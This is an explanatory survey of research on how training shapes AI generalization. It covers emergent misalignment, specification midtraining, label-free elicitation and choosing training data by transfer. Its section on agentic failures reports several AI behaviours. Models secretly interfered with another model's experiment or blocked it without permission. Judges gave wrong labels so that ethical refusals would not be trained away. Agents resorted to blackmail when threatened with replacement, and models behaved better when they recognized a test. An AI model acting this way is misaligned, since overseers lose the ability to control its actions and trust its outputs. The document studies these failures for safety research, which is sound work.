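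Models can learn to show a behaviour only under a condition that was present in training, even when the condition has nothing to do with the behaviour. In one experiment with a Qwen model, the training responses were playful and in French, and every user message began with the same instruction. Without that instruction, the model largely stopped being playful and using French. Training with thousands of different wordings of the instruction restored most of the French. In a similar experiment with Spanish and capital letters, however, an irrelevant fixed prompt made the habits spread further.

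Anthropic's reinforcement learning used harmful requests in chats with a short system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) or none. In their easiest change, Kutasov and colleagues added tool definitions and more varied system prompts to some of these chats but left the users' requests unchanged. The tools were never useful for the request, and no chat became an agent task. Even so, the model improved faster on the honeypot evaluations. The researchers call the improvement small but significant. Because they changed the tools and system prompts together, they can't say how much each contributed.

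An overseer can add this kind of variety with almost no extra work, since the right response to the request usually stays the same. A bank could take its existing conversations about fraud and add the tool definitions its agents will have and several versions of their standing instructions.

### Misconduct can spread from narrow data

Harmful training data can have the opposite problem, called emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations. For instance, a model trained only to write insecure code may also endorse extremist politics.

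Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, studied which properties of the data determine where the misconduct appears. They combined three topics (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarizing) and fine-tuned models on 4,100 harmful responses from one combination at a time. They tested every model on all 12 combinations. An AI judge counted a response as misconduct only if it was harmful and coherent.

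Misconduct depended more on the task than on the topic. It was usually most common when the test had the same task as the training data, even if the topic was new. The training task also determined how far misconduct spread. For a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, the average misconduct rate across all 12 tests was 62.7% after training on harmful tutoring, 52.3% after advice, 46.7% after critique and 24.2% after summarizing. Across training topics, the average ranged only from 45.5% to 47.9%.

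In a further experiment, Askin and colleagues tested transfer in both directions by training a new copy of a Qwen model to match the word probabilities of a badly behaved copy. When the bad copy had learned from medical tutoring, the new copy misbehaved on 65.2% of medical tutoring prompts and 25.8% of sports summaries. When the bad copy had learned from sports summaries, the new copy misbehaved on 8.5% of tutoring prompts and 24.5% of summaries. Misconduct learned from tutoring therefore appeared in summaries about as often as misconduct learned from summaries, but the latter rarely appeared in tutoring. These results come from single training runs, without the untrained model's rates on the same prompts for comparison, so they show only the rough size of the asymmetry.

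A likely reason is that tutoring gives a model more chances to do harm than summarizing a given text, which leaves little room for a response that is harmful but still coherent. Askin and colleagues had a judge rate how much room each prompt left, before seeing any response, and prompts with more room generally produced more misconduct. In an artificial language where they controlled all the training data, misconduct also spread further from tasks the model had learned well, but that comparison included only six tasks.

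The choice of combination mattered much less for repairing a misbehaving model. Fine-tuning the model on good responses from almost any of the 12 combinations brought misconduct close to zero, whichever task had caused it. As with the refusals taught in English, the good responses may only have restored conduct that the models had learned in earlier safety training.

Preventing the spread during harmful training is harder. Researchers have tried this in experiments on selective generalization, which means learning a narrow behaviour without its wider side effects. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on harmful medical advice and mixed in about 300 examples of good behaviour. The model still became broadly misaligned. Giving the good examples enough weight to prevent this made the model worse at the narrow task. A better method used the same examples to penalize changes from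 the original model:

loss = loss on the narrow task + β · (divergence from the original model on the good examples)

The divergence measures how far the fine-tuned model's word probabilities have moved from the original ones, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Both methods use the same examples, but the penalty trains the model to keep its old behaviour, while the mixture only trains it to reproduce certain responses.

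In a second experiment, a small Gemma model learned to find greatest common divisors from data in which users who proposed an answer were always right. It then began to agree with users who were wrong, although no training example showed this. Adding examples that corrected users about capital cities did not stop it from agreeing with wrong answers in mathematics; only corrections on the same kind of problem did. An overseer who fine-tunes an assistant for a new task should therefore include examples of good conduct on that task rather than rely on a general safety set.

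Researchers disagree about why narrow misconduct spreads so far. Some argue, in earlier work reviewed in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), that a model learns a generally bad character more easily than bad conduct in one task. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that the competing accounts rest on different data, models and training methods, so nobody can test them against each other. The spread is also uneven. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's internal activity on a test question before fine-tuning could help predict how well it behaved on that question afterwards.

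The idea of a general character might also explain why training on narrow examples of good conduct had so little effect on Claude, though this is conjecture. A model that already declines the unethical option 78% of the time can imitate another refusal without changing its character, while a harmful answer conflicts with what it has learned about being a helpful assistant. Fixed formats also limit how far misconduct spreads, since emergent misalignment is weaker when the test uses a different system prompt from training.

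### Studying the specification first

How far trained conduct generalizes also depends on what the model read before fine-tuning. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, added a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning in which a model reads synthetic documents about its specification, the text that describes how it should behave. In a deliberately trivial first test, two copies of a Llama model read different documents and then received identical fine-tuning on cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. The first copy's documents attributed these preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the second's to a liking for American things. After fine-tuning, the first copy preferred cheaper art and transport, and the second took more pro-American positions on politics.

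The next experiment applied the method to agents. Two 32-billion-parameter Qwen models were first trained on documents about a specification that discusses self-preservation and explains why good ends do not justify harmful means. They were then fine-tuned on single questions and answers, with no tools or long tasks. In tests where an email agent discovers that it may be replaced, misconduct fell from 68% to 5% for one model and from 54% to 7% for the other. With fine-tuning alone, on examples that included written reasoning, the rates were 48% and 14%. Training on the documents alone also reduced misconduct much less than the combination.

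Li and colleagues needed 10 to 60 times fewer fine-tuning examples for a similar result when the models read the specification first, although this does not count the 41 million tokens of documents. But with enough examples that included written reasoning, one of the models did about as well without the documents.

A transfer map therefore describes a particular model at a particular stage of training. Training on cheese preferences had a different effect on art preferences when the earlier reading changed, so an asymmetry between two situations could change too. Li and colleagues did not measure an asymmetry directly, because they did not train on art and test on cheese. An overseer who adds a stage of this kind should then remeasure the important transfer effects.

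Explanations seem to help here as well. Li and colleagues compared a specification of five bare rules with two longer versions, one that explained the reasons for the rules and one that added detailed subrules. Both longer versions reduced misconduct, but explanations did more to stop models from misusing a safety rule to justify harm. In one model, the rate of such misuse fell from 20% to 2% with explanations and to 12% with subrules. This agrees with Anthropic's results on Claude, but three researchers worked on both studies, so the two are not fully independent.

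Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, found that the effect is easy to undo. They had models read about a charter with seven rules, then fine-tuned them to assign trading ships to routes, using examples in which following the charter and maximizing profit led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, GLM-4.5-Air followed the charter 90% of the time. When the researchers replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples with ones that favoured profit, the rate fell to 13%. Ordinary chat tests did not reveal the change, because both versions knew and endorsed the charter about equally well.

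The documents also only partly made up for demonstrations missing from the fine-tuning examples. In another experiment, those examples covered five of the seven rules. GLM-4.5-Air followed the other two 53% of the time if it had been trained on the documents about the charter and 19% if it had not. For a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, the figures were 37% and 26%. The benefit was smaller still when the documents described those two rules but did not demonstrate them.

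These results help explain OpenAI's finding that documents about AI behaviour did not improve its model's conduct as an agent. OpenAI followed the documents with training in mathematics, coding and other reasoning, but no safety training, so the model never saw the demonstrations that made the documents effective for Li and colleagues. The two companies' results also overlap more than they first appear to, because OpenAI counted a blackmail scenario among its chat tests, and the documents did help there. Its agent tests measured other behaviour, such as cheating on impossible coding problems.

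### Failures that remained in mid-2026

In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) searched for new failures in models from six developers. In one scenario, an agent at an AI company objects to an experiment on another model. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered with the experiment in 11 of 20 runs. No Claude model interfered secretly, but Claude Opus 4.6 blocked or changed the experiment without permission in 13 of 20 runs and told the team. Claude Opus 4.7 did this in only 2.

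Claude models were also unreliable judges when the correct label conflicted with their values. Lynch and colleagues showed them transcripts in which a model had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, and asked whether that model had followed the instruction. When told that the correct label, "non-compliant", would be used to train such refusals away, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label 85.6% of the time. When told that the opposite label would be used to train them away, it gave the wrong label 16.7% of the time. A stricter definition of compliance cut the 85.6% error rate to 6.7%, mostly because the model then declined to give a label.

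In these cases the models acted on ethical views, but in ways their overseers had not authorized. Advice about dilemmas may teach a model to recognize what is wrong without teaching it that it may do little about the wrong on its own. Lynch and colleagues did not test whether any particular training caused the failures. An overseer can still include training examples in which the assistant objects openly, declines to continue and takes no further action.

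Low rates in such tests should be read cautiously. A model that never fails in 20 runs could still have a true failure rate of up to 16%. Lynch and colleagues also refined their scenarios against particular models, so their rates are not a fair way to rank developers. A model may also behave better because it recognizes that it is being tested. When researchers suppressed the internal activity that represents this recognition in Claude Sonnet 4.5, its blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7%. Sonnet 4.5 had been trained on honeypot-like scenarios, so its good conduct may have depended partly on the situation resembling them.

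### Which situations to label

An overseer should identify the conflict behind the misconduct they fear and look for a simpler situation with the same conflict. For example, a bank worried that an agent will alter a record to meet a target for settling complaints could write conversations in which an employee under the same pressure asks for advice. Specialists can judge a page of advice much faster than a long series of actions, and they can use the time saved to improve the responses. Each response should explain why the record matters and what the employee can properly do instead. According to Anthropic's evidence, rewriting the responses a second time helps more than producing more first drafts.

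Some of the data should still come from real agent tasks. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) trained agents directly on safe conduct, and 84% of the improvement survived later training for helpfulness. Agent examples are most important for rules with no natural equivalent in conversation, such as limits on which files an agent may open. Every rule that would be serious to break needs at least some demonstrations, because descriptions alone transferred poorly in the charter experiments.

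The bank should also search its other training data for examples that reward breaking the rules. Even a few sales examples in which an agent skips an approval and earns a high score could outweigh a long policy document. A chat test may not reveal the damage, so the bank has to test the agent while it does its job.

For that test, the bank should hold out whole kinds of task. For example, *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026) trains on 24 tasks and tests on six others. If the bank's training data comes from complaint handling, the test can use loan applications or account closures. Honeypot scenarios are more useful in the test than in the training data, because a model trained on them may pass without behaving any better elsewhere.

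## Estimating transfer to tasks nobody can label

Every entry in a transfer map is a difference between two scores on the target task, so the map can't cover tasks that nobody can label, which may be the ones that matter most. An example is handling the complaints that the bank's own specialists can't settle.

Bowkis and colleagues describe two ways to close the gap. Researchers could learn enough about generalization to predict transfer without scoring the true task, or they could find better ways to score it. Until one of these works, overseers have to rely on a substitute. They can choose pairs of tasks that people can score and that resemble the jump from checkable to uncheckable work, measure transfer between them, and assume that the real jump behaves similarly.

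### Testing by analogy

Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, built 69 such pairs, each a distribution shift from a source to a target. They compare the method to testing aircraft parts in a wind tunnel, where finding a fault is cheaper and safer than in the air. They trained Llama reward models on the source to choose which of two responses better followed an instruction, then tested them on the target, where guessing scores 50%.

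Some shifts are large, such as from programming to American history or from easy visual puzzles to hard ones. Others test whether the model has learned a particular wrong lesson. In one such shift, the better response is always the shorter one in the source data and always the longer one in the target data.

Clymer and colleagues measure success with what they call differential elicitation:

differential elicitation = (S − Z) / T

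Differential elicitation is (S − Z)/T, where S is accuracy on the target after training on the source, Z is the accuracy of a baseline that picks whichever response the untrained model finds more probable, and T is the best accuracy achieved by training on the target itself. It resembles the supervision gap recovered, but it divides by T instead of T − Z, so perfect transfer scores less than 100%. If Z is 50%, S is 70% and T is 90%, differential elicitation is 22%, and perfect transfer would score 44%.

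The large shifts gave encouraging results. A 30-billion-parameter model that had trained only on Python problems chose the better answer to 84% of American history questions. But models with the same kind of training often did badly on the probing targets:

| Source | Target | Baseline (%) | After training on source (%) | Best with target data (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Python code | Common misconceptions | 40.7 | 58.8 | 93.9 |
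| Python code | Requests for wrong answers | 18.4 | 42.4 | 95.2 |
| Mathematics | Offers of a reward for disobeying | 48.3 | 45.6 | 91.9 |
| Visual puzzles | Trick questions | 36.8 | 13.2 | 100.0 |
| Visual puzzles | Temptations to mimic the user | 51.6 | 94.4 | 96.8 |

The last column shows that the model could tell good responses from bad ones on all five targets, but on the first four, training on the source had not taught it to use that distinction reliably. Across all the shifts, its choices were correct 66% of the time and agreed with the baseline 70% of the time, so "prefers probable text" described its behaviour slightly better than "judges whether a response follows the instruction".

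The reason for this preference is unclear. The better response was usually also the more probable one in training, so the models may have learned to favor probable text. If so, the sources where the better response was most often the more probable one should have produced the errors most like the baseline's, but the correlation was only 0.2. Clymer and colleagues also suggest, again on weak evidence, that models detect features common in pretraining text, such as a helpful and agreeable tone, more readily than rare ones.

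The comparison of training methods used 15 diverse shifts on which ordinary fine-tuning generalized poorly. Fine-tuning a small set of added weights gave an average differential elicitation of 4%. Matching the best accuracy reached with target data would have given 48%. The best method, mass mean shift, reached 12%. It averages the model's internal activity separately over good and bad responses, subtracts one average from the other to get a direction, and classifies new responses by whether their activity points along or against that direction.

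Part of that improvement comes from avoiding a wrong generalization, not from learning the intended one. On the shift from shorter to longer responses, mass mean shift scored 63% and fine-tuning scored zero. But a random direction scored 52%, because the baseline was almost always wrong and guessing greatly improved on it. On 6 of the 15 shifts, mass mean shift scored near or below chance.

Clymer and colleagues did not study whether transfer is stronger in one direction than the other. Their list includes two pairs in both directions (code with American history, and mathematics with cooking), but they never compare the two effects. They reversed further shifts only to investigate the preference for probable text. The collection therefore helps show whether training transfers to a target, but it provides little evidence about which member of a pair is the better source.

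Small models gave a fair indication of how the largest would generalize. Across the 69 shifts, the accuracies of a 7-billion-parameter model correlated at 0.90 with those of the 30-billion-parameter model. An overseer can therefore use a small model to look for likely failures, though the refusal experiments across languages are a reason to repeat the important tests at full size. Greater size did not remove the problem, since it improved average accuracy on the large shifts but not on the probing ones.

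### When the analogy fails

An idealized calculation shows how much depends on the choice of pairs. Suppose an overseer measures transfer on m stand-in pairs, and the real jump is a random draw from the same population. Each of the m + 1 jumps is then equally likely to be the worst, so the real one does worse than every stand-in with probability

1 / (m + 1)

With 15 pairs, that is about 6%. But the real jump is the one that was too hard to score, not a random draw, so it probably lies at or beyond the edge of the population. Selection can also make transfer look less reliable than it is. Clymer and colleagues chose their 15 shifts because fine-tuning did badly on them, so six near-failures in 15 can't be used to estimate how often transfer fails in general.

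A more serious problem is that stand-in tasks have trustworthy labels because people can judge them, so the correct answer is nearly always the one a careful person would approve. A model that has learned to predict approval will pass every test of this kind but may fail on the real task, where people approve of wrong answers. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that models could do well on all of their tasks by imitating human judgement.

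Better stand-ins include cases where approval and correctness differ. Bowkis and colleagues propose tasks that experts find easy to judge and non-experts find hard. The bank could train a model on complaints that new employees can settle, test it on complaints that those employees often get wrong, and have senior specialists mark the results. They also propose research problems that people solved after the model's training cutoff, which have known answers the model has not read. In both kinds of task, the model can make errors that look convincing to the supervisor, but someone still has to know the answer.

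How the overseer will use the reward model also matters. A reward model that is right on average may be good enough to sort existing responses. But if it supplies rewards, training will push the model being trained toward responses that it wrongly scores highly, so the reward model's worst errors matter more than its average accuracy. An accuracy score on a stand-in task does not show how bad those errors are.

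### How easy labels can teach the wrong feature

Suppose raters mark statements as true or false, and everything they mark is easy:

| Statement | True | Commonly believed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easy: Paris is the capital of France. | Yes | Yes |
| Easy: Spiders have four legs. | No | No |
| Hard: a medical claim that most people accept and that later research will refute | No | Yes |

Two rules, "true" and "commonly believed", fit the labels equally well, as with safety examples that never include tools. The two differ only on the hard statement, which nobody can yet label, so testing on more easy statements can't distinguish them.

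A large dataset doesn't solve this problem. Let n be the number of labelled statements, and let s be the share on which truth and common belief disagree. Raters may share the common belief, so let r be the proportion of those statements that they label wrongly. If they label everything else correctly, then

training mistakes of "true" = n · s · r

training mistakes of "commonly believed" = n · s · (1 − r)

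Suppose a dataset has 1,000 labelled statements, and what is true differs from what is commonly believed on only 20 of them. If raters mislabel 5 of those 20, a model that predicts what is true will disagree with 5 of the 20 labels, and a model that predicts what is commonly believed will disagree with 15. Adding 10,000 statements on which truth and common belief agree would not change either count. If raters mislabel more than half of the 20, the labels will fit common belief better than truth.

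When the labels don't separate two features, the outcome depends on the model and the training method. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) deliberately created this situation in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the prompt named Alice and to follow a plausible wrong rule when it named Bob. On addition problems, for example, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high. The researchers then trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, on Alice's easy questions. For those questions, "the correct answer" and "the answer the model will give" are the same, so a probe could learn either.

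On Bob's hard questions, the best kind of probe mostly tracked the correct answer. It ranked a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one with probability 0.79, where guessing gives 0.5. Probes trained on Bob's wrong answers scored 0.53 and the ceiling was 0.87, so the best kind recovered about three quarters of the gap between them. With the same labels, probes on the network's middle layers tended to follow the truth, while probes on later layers sometimes followed the model's answer. Mallen and colleagues also trained probes on Bob's answers and tested them on Alice's questions, and those probes did not simply follow the model's output either. The researchers tested transfer from easy to hard questions, but not from hard to easy.

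### Labels from the model itself

If easy labels can mislead, an overseer might do without labels. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, had a pretrained model label a dataset and then fine-tuned it on those labels. Their algorithm searches for the set of labels D with the highest value of

U(D) = α · P(D) − I(D)

P(D) measures how well the labels predict one another. For each example, the model is given all the other examples with their labels and assigns a probability to this example's label. P(D) is the sum of the logarithms of those probabilities. I(D) counts contradictions, such as marking two different answers to the same sum as correct, and α sets the balance between the two terms in U(D). The search starts with a few random labels, usually eight. It then adds or revises one label at a time, repairs contradictions, keeps every change that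 raises U(D) and occasionally keeps one that lowers it.

When judging solutions to arithmetic word problems, models trained on these labels scored 77.0%, compared with 78.1% after training on correct labels. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, the scores were 90.9% and 92.0%. When judging which of two responses was more helpful and harmless, models trained with the label-free method scored 68.0%, and those trained on ordinary human labels scored 65.5%. Wen and colleagues also tested a task that people do badly, identifying which of two blog posts a man wrote. Five annotators scored 60%, while the label-free method and training on correct labels both reached about 80%.

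They then used a version of the method to train a reward model for an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant matched one trained with Anthropic's production-grade human labels. Another Claude reward model scored it higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and code.

U(D) does not specifically favour truth. Labels for "commonly believed" would also predict one another and could avoid the same contradictions, so the method finds whichever coherent concept the model most readily associates with the task. The TruthfulQA result is encouraging because truth and common belief often differ on that benchmark, and the 70-billion-parameter model evidently associated the task more readily with truth. Wen and colleagues could not inspect Llama's pretraining data, so they can't rule out that it contained some of the answers.

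The method fails when the model doesn't already have the concept the overseer wants. Wen and colleagues invented a person who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, then asked a model to label which of two poems was better. The model did no better than guessing, because nothing in its understanding of good poetry favours poems that mention the sun. Similarly, a model may already know what honesty is, but somebody has to tell it the bank's £10,000 approval limit.

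Other label-free signals have become unreliable during long training. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) rewarded models either for certainty or for agreeing with the majority of their own answers. Only models specialized in mathematics improved, and only with majority voting. In prolonged training, models learned to raise the reward without getting better at the tasks.

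### Tests in which truth is less prominent

Most evaluations of these methods use clean benchmarks, where truth may be the most obvious difference between the examples. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, built datasets without this advantage. They tested label-free methods alongside a probe trained on easy labelled comparisons of two numbers. All the methods used Llama models with 8 or 70 billion parameters, which judged claims without writing out their reasoning.

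In the first test, a model had to pick the correct one of two solutions to a word problem. Canavan and colleagues added a feature to one solution at random, so it carried no information about which was right:

| Feature added to a random solution | Usual change in accuracy, compared with unmodified problems |
| --- | --- |
| A professor agrees with its answer | A fall of more than 10 pp |
| It has extra exclamation marks and other punctuation | Within 5 pp |
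| It is in the past or future tense | Within 2 pp |

The harm probably depends on how prominent the feature is to the model. Whether an authority agrees seems to be far more prominent than grammatical tense.

Such features also occur naturally in real text. Canavan and colleagues used political statements that each had a label for accuracy and an unrelated label for political leaning. When the prompt asked about leaning, every method's answers matched leaning better than accuracy. When the prompt asked whether the statement was factually correct, nearly all the methods' answers still matched leaning better. Comments from news sites gave a similar result. When the prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit, the answers from all but one method matched the toxicity labels at least about as well as the explicitness labels. Naming a feature in the prompt was usually not enough to make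 a method judge that feature rather than the other one.

The second test varied the share of correct solutions in the unlabelled training data. Two label-free probes did at least as well with only incorrect solutions as with a balanced set, but significantly worse with only correct ones. The first result is unexpected. These probes compare the model's internal activity after "Is this claim true? Yes" and after "Is this claim true? No", after subtracting the average activity for each ending. If every claim is wrong, the "yes" version is always false and the "no" version always true, so the subtraction should also remove the information about truth. Nobody has explained why the two cases differ, and an overseer with unlabelled data cannot know which one applies. The probe trained on number comparisons was unaffected because it never used those data.

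The third test mixed word problems with political claims that have no definite answer, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method would be confident about the mathematics and uncertain about the politics. Canavan and colleagues measured this by the share of the variation in scores that came from within the mathematics problems:

relative confidence = ½ Var(G) / Var(X)

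G is the set of scores on mathematics, and X is an equal mixture of the mathematics and political scores. The value is 50% when the two sets of scores have the same distribution and approaches 100% when the political scores cluster around the mathematics average. Every method without correct labels for the task stayed below 60%, including some that separated right from wrong mathematics well. One label-free method, which repeatedly gives the model its own previous labels as examples, ended up marking every politically liberal answer as correct.

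Canavan and colleagues then tried combining methods. They hoped to use unlabelled hard data to find the features the model uses, and easy labels to identify which of those features represents truth. One version trained a single probe on both kinds of data. Another took 128 or 256 candidate directions in the model's internal activity and gave more weight to those that classified the easy examples well. A third used no labels and weighted the candidates by how much they agreed with one another.

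The combinations sometimes helped, but none did so reliably. On the political statements, only ensembles built from the main directions of variation in the hard data gave answers that followed accuracy more than political leaning, and they failed on the news comments. Weighting by easy examples gives a candidate that tracks common belief as much weight as one that tracks truth if both fit the easy labels. More unlabelled data can also hurt. When Mallen and colleagues fitted two label-free probes to all their examples instead of only Alice's easy ones, the share of the gap the probes recovered fell from 54% to 15% for one and 36% for the other.

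These experiments used probes and prompts, so fine-tuned models might do better. The results are still a warning against trusting a method just because it works on a standard benchmark, since a failure on a task without labels would not show up in any score.

### A rule for choosing easy data

The calculation with true and commonly believed statements suggests that, for each feature that might stand in for truth, an overseer should include easy examples where the right answer is certain and that feature gives the wrong one. For common belief, these could be well-documented misconceptions and surprising facts. For deference to authority, they could be simple sums that a professor in the prompt gets wrong. At the bank, they could be polite, detailed complaints that should fail and rude, two-line complaints that should succeed.

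These examples need the most careful labels in the dataset because they are the most likely to fool a rater. For a refuted belief or an old case with a known outcome, the bank can use the recorded answer instead of someone's impression.

Ideally, the rival feature should match the label on half of the "true" examples and half of the "false" examples, so that it doesn't help the model predict the labels. A few separating examples may not be enough. In some of the shifts that Clymer and colleagues tested, replacing about 6 of 650 training examples with examples from the target greatly improved generalization. But the model that had learned to prefer shorter responses still preferred them when 10% of its training examples contradicted that preference.

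In preliminary tests, Canavan and colleagues made their training data more varied by adding further sets of simple true and false statements to the number comparisons, but this had little effect on results for the word problems. The number comparisons contained no professors, so the probe could not learn from them to ignore one. Nobody has tested whether adding mistaken professors would have fixed the problem, but the experiment would be inexpensive.

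The overseer should also include some questions that have no definite answer and label them as such. Canavan and colleagues did this for a probe trained with correct labels. They gave political claims a target halfway between true and false, and the probe handled the mixture of mathematics and politics well.

Some of the separating examples should stay out of training. If a model does well on ordinary easy cases but badly on held-out cases where a polite complaint should fail, it has learned to reward politeness, and the bank can discover this without labeling any hard complaints. A good score rules out only the features that someone thought to test. Specialists can look for others by reading the cases on which two trained models disagree, particularly when the models did equally well on all the easy ones.

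## Combining the choices into one training set

An overseer can compare difficulty levels, languages and situations separately, but hard English problems, Swahili labels and reviews of an agent's actions all come out of the same budget. The overseer therefore has to choose the set of sources that together improve the most behaviour.

### The coverage problem

Let T(s,t) be the transfer from source s to target t, w(t) the weight the overseer gives to target t, and c(s) the cost of labelling source s. Assume for now that each target benefits from whichever chosen source helps it most. The overseer then wants the set of sources S with the highest value of

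F(S) = Σ w(t) · [largest T(s,t) among the sources s in S]

where the sum runs over all targets and the costs c(s) add up to no more than the budget. F is a graded form of coverage, since it counts how much each target improves and not just whether it does. Dong (2026), in *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, treats the same sum as a facility location problem, like deciding where to build warehouses when the best-placed one will serve each customer.

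Here is an invented example. Each entry is the gain from the source as a share of the gain from the target's own data, so the diagonal entries are all 1:

| Source | Easy English chat | Hard English | Low-resource language | Agent tasks | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy English chat | 1 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 2.4 |
| Hard English | 0.9 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 2.6 |
| Low-resource language | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.1 | 2.1 |
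| Agent tasks | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 1 | 2.3 |

If the targets have equal weights and the sources equal costs, the best single source is hard English. With money for two sources, the overseer takes the larger entry in each column and adds up the four results:

| Sources chosen | Total | Worst-served target | Total if hard labels contain errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy chat and hard English | 2.8 | 0.3 | 2.54 |
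| Easy chat and low-resource language | 2.9 | 0.2 | 2.9 |
| Easy chat and agent tasks | 3.2 | 0.5 | 3.2 |
| Hard English and low-resource language | 3.2 | 0.3 | 2.76 |
| Hard English and agent tasks | 3.3 | 0.4 | 2.84 |
| Low-resource language and agent tasks | 3.0 | 0.4 | 3.0 |

The best pair is hard English and agent tasks. The last column shows the results if wrong labels, which are more common on hard examples, cut every entry in the hard English row by a fifth. Easy chat and agent tasks then become the best pair, at 3.2 against 2.84.

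Ignoring the direction of transfer also changes which data the overseer chooses. Suppose the overseer averages the two directions of each pair, so that easy and hard English each appear to recover 0.8 of the gain on the other. Easy chat then appears to have the highest total, at 2.75, compared with 2.55 for hard English. The overseer would label easy chat and get 2.4, but hard English would have given 2.6. With two sources, the overseer would choose easy chat and agent tasks, and get 0.1 less than the best two sources would give.

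### The greedy method

Four sources make only 15 possible sets, so the overseer can check them all. The number roughly doubles with each added source, but a computer can still check the million or so sets that 20 sources make in seconds. For longer lists, the overseer can use the greedy method, which starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds the source that raises F the most until the budget runs out.

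In the example, the greedy method picks hard English (2.6), then agent tasks (adding 0.7), then the low-resource language (adding 0.6) and finally easy chat (adding 0.1). At every size, the set it picks is also the best possible one. Easy chat has the second-highest total on its own, but it comes last because hard English already recovers 90% of the gain on easy chat.

The greedy method doesn't always find the best set. But if every source costs the same and no transfer is negative, its total is at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the best possible total. The guarantee relies on diminishing returns. A new source helps a target only by the amount it beats the best source already chosen, and that amount never increases as the set grows.

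Suppose the best set of k sources has a total of M. Adding all k of them to the current set would close the whole gap between its total and M, so at least one of them must close 1/k of the gap. The greedy method adds a source at least as good as that one. Each step therefore leaves at most a share 1 − 1/k of the gap, and after k steps

greedy total ≥ [1 − (1 − 1/k)^k] · M

The guaranteed share is 75% for two sources and 70% for three, and it approaches 63% as the number of sources grows. Dong points out that this guarantee applies to F, not to the trained model's accuracy.

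When costs differ, greedily picking the source with the highest gain per pound can produce a much worse set than the budget allows. Suppose the budget is £1,000, one source costs £10 and adds 0.02, and another costs £1,000 and adds 1.9. The cheaper source adds slightly more per pound, but buying it leaves too little money for the other. A simple safeguard is to compare the greedy set with the best single source within the budget and keep the better one.

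### Taskonomy

In *Taskonomy* (2018), Zamir, Sax and colleagues solved an early version of the coverage problem for computer vision. They assembled 4 million images of indoor scenes, each with labels for 26 tasks, such as estimating depth, finding edges and classifying the scene. They trained one network per task and froze the part of each that turns an image into an internal representation. They then trained a small second network to do a different task from that representation, using 8 to 120 times less data. They measured transfer by how well the second network did.

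The whole map took about 3,000 transfers and 47,886 GPU-hours. It was directed, since transfer between two tasks could work better one way than the other, and some of the directions were surprising. For example, transfer was better from surface normals to depth than from depth to normals. Surface normals describe which way each surface faces, and they can be derived from depth with simple calculus, so the opposite result might have been expected.

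An optimizer then chose which tasks to label, given a budget, the cost of each task's labels and the importance of each target. For each target, it chose either training on the target's own labels or a single transfer from one or more sources. It found the exact optimum in a fraction of a second. For one set of ten tasks, this approach needed about two-thirds fewer labels than training each task separately, with nearly the same performance. It also performed much better than random choices of sources and transfers.

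An optimizer can't help much if the table it works from shows little transfer. *BrainTaskonomy* (2026) applied the method to brain-imaging tasks and found positive transfer in only 36 of 154 source-target pairs. It reports limited benefit when each transfer used a single source, and gains only when transfers could combine several.

An overseer of a language model can reuse the optimizer, but should be careful with the rest of the method. Zamir and colleagues gave each target its own small network on top of frozen representations, so training for one target could not damage another. Their map also has no negative entries, because it ranks the sources for each target by how often one beats another on test images, and even the worst source gets a positive score. Every target needed some labelled images to train its small network, so the method can't be used for targets that nobody can label.

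### When sources interfere

A language model usually learns from all the chosen data together, in the same weights. This makes it important that F counts only the best source for each target and ignores any harm from the others. In Siboni and Rostami's mixtures, adding critiques lowered accuracy on multi-hop questions even when helpful sources were present.

Interference also removes the guarantee for the greedy method. Suppose that mixing hard English with any other source lowers the effect of hard English on the hard English target from 1 to 0.5. The greedy method still starts with hard English, which is the best single source, then adds agent tasks and reaches 2.8. Easy chat and agent tasks would give 3.2, but the greedy method can't switch to that pair because it never removes a source. With stronger interference, its result could be a much smaller share of the best total.

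A map made from one source at a time may not reveal such problems. In *Which Tasks Should Be Learned Together in Multi-task Learning?*, Standley, Zamir and colleagues (2019) trained a network on each of the 31 possible combinations of five Taskonomy tasks. Of the ten possible pairs, depth and surface normals had the strongest transfer in the Taskonomy map, averaged over both directions. Yet a small network that learned both did slightly worse on average than two separate networks, each half its size. Across the ten pairs, the correlation between transfer and the benefit of joint training was −0.12. Ten pairs are too few to rule out a moderate correlation, but the map would have been a poor guide to which of these tasks to train together.

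Joint training can benefit only one of the tasks involved. In the small network, training with surface normals improved each of the other four tasks, by 6.2% on average, but performance on surface normals fell in all four pairings, by 4.8% on average. A task can therefore be worth adding because it improves other tasks, even if the model gets worse at the task itself.

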